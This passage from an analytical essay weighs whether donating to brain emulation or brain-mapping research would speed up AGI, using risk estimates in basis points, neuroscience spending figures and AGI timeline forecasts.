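The strongest argument against funding brain emulation is that it might speed up dangerous AI. A 2026 online essay accepts that a complete human emulation would probably be good for humanity, but argues that trying to build one is harmful by default. Some parts of the problem are much easier than others, so researchers will solve them long before the rest, and these early solutions could include some of the brain's methods of learning. AI developers have more money and are better at turning such ideas into products, so they would benefit before any safety project had a working emulation. In this view, solving 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and only nearly complete success does good.

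Filling gaps with machine learning would make this worse. If researchers can't measure how some part of the brain works, they may train a network to do the same job. The result might be as capable as the original but less human, which would remove the main reason to trust an emulation.

At least one existing company might use the results. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a start-up that wants to build brain-inspired AI models needing much less power than language models. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan during fundraising and names Thomas Reardon, who led work on Meta's Neural Band, as the person behind it. Flourish's reported round was five times the size of a $100 million gift. That makes any one donor's contribution to brain-inspired AI look small,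 but a well-funded company would be ready to use whatever the donor's project published.

According to the 2023 argument, a project to emulate whole people would probably do harm, but that objection doesn't apply to brain mapping. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much as the weights of a trained network do, and reveals little about how the animal learned it. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex so heavily that another large map would add little. Researchers who understand algorithms have paid much less attention to the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a whole-brain map would show them more about motives than about learning.

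He also considers it impractical to copy a brain without understanding it. Even the fastest modern computers can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong in real time, although any computer can run a version of the game.

This defence is stronger for a bare wiring map than for a program that also records activity and measures how synapses change, because the rules governing those changes are learning rules. According to the online estimate, a serious program to study those rules would be the most valuable early investment in human emulation, though also the least likely to deliver. The research most valuable to a donor who wants emulated people is therefore also the research that the critics fear most, while a donor who wants maps of reward circuits could leave most of it out.

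The online estimate puts the harm at about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress (3%) by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending that $100 million represents (7%), which gives 0.21% of a year. The estimate doesn't depend on the date of AGI, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute to AI but also makes the gift a smaller share of the spending.

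The 3% comes from a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. Two are listed as strongly influenced by neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Five more have a weak link, and the other 13, including the transformer and training from human feedback, have none. This record suggests that mapping reward circuits won't speed up AI much, but also that the maps may not improve AI motives much. Advocates reply that hardly anyone has tried to copy motives from the brain, so past advances are a poor guide. That may be true, but then past advances are also weaker evidence that the maps won't speed up AI.

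The spending figure is uncertain too. The estimate is based on $1 to $2 billion a year for the relevant neuroscience, but it also includes figures of $0.5 billion and $2 to $4 billion elsewhere. Using those instead would give a result between 0.3 and 2 days. An average of a few days can also include a small chance of a large effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience finds an idea that brings AGI forward by five years. A $100 million gift would be about 0.7% of the decade's relevant spending, so it would have roughly a 1 in 750 chance of being responsible for such an idea.

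The author calls the acceleration of AGI negligible, but the gift's benefit is also tiny. Bringing emulations forward reduces existential risk by 0.03 basis points. If the gift also brings AGI forward by 0.21% of a year, the two effects cancel when a year of extra preparation reduces existential risk by about 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points). Many people who worry enough about AI to fund emulation would put that figure far higher. At 100 basis points a year, the harm would be 0.21 basis points, seven times the benefit.

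The same comparison is less unfavourable to maps. Suppose mapping speeds up AI a third as much per dollar as neuroscience in general, because it reveals less about learning. At 100 basis points a year, mapping would then do about 0.7 basis points of harm per billion dollars, and a $300 million map would need a 0.2% chance of success to break even. If scanning became ten times cheaper, each dollar would buy more of both the useful data and the dangerous data. Cheaper scanning would therefore improve a mapping project that was already worthwhile, but it couldn't make a harmful one worthwhile.

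### How the answer depends on when advanced AI arrives

Forecasts of advanced AI published in 2026 differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters use different definitions. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a first general AI system.

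The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047. Under the survey's definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

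The table applies these dates to both plans. The scores for emulated people are based on the months saved in the online estimate, and the mapping dates are based on the assumption that the NIH begins a mouse scan in 2033.

| AGI arrives | Emulated people, basis points per billion dollars | State of a mouse map |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | about 0.25 | No whole-brain map at any price |
| 2032 | about 0.3 | A donor might have finished a scan, with AI left to trace it |
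| 2047–2050 | about 0.1 | Finished around 2043, or 2040 with a donor's extra microscopes |

The score for emulated people hardly changes between the first two rows. The last row is the least reliable because the online estimate assumes that AGI comes first. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, so if AGI took until 2050, emulation might come first. Emulations could then be useful without a halt, so the 10% chance of a halt would no longer apply. But Schons's later dates run from the late 2060s to the 2090s, so a donor shouldn't rely on this.

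The value of brain maps depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, a whole-brain project started now would finish too late to influence its design. A donor who bought 100 transmission electron microscopes in 2028 might have a complete set of images by 2032, but only if whole-brain staining worked on the first attempt. Researchers would then have about a year to use the images.

If AGI arrives in 2047, researchers would have about four years to study the circuits using the NIH's own map, or seven if a donor paid for extra microscopes. The donor's money would help most if AGI arrived between about 2035 and the early 2040s, when researchers might otherwise have no finished map.

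A donor who expects AGI soon but still wants to learn about motives could pay to scan part of a brain. At the Harvard-led project's cost of $2.2 to $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, scanning 10 cubic millimetres of hypothalamus and brainstem would cost $22 to $33 million. That project has five years to map a similar volume, so a gift made now might produce results around 2031 or 2032.
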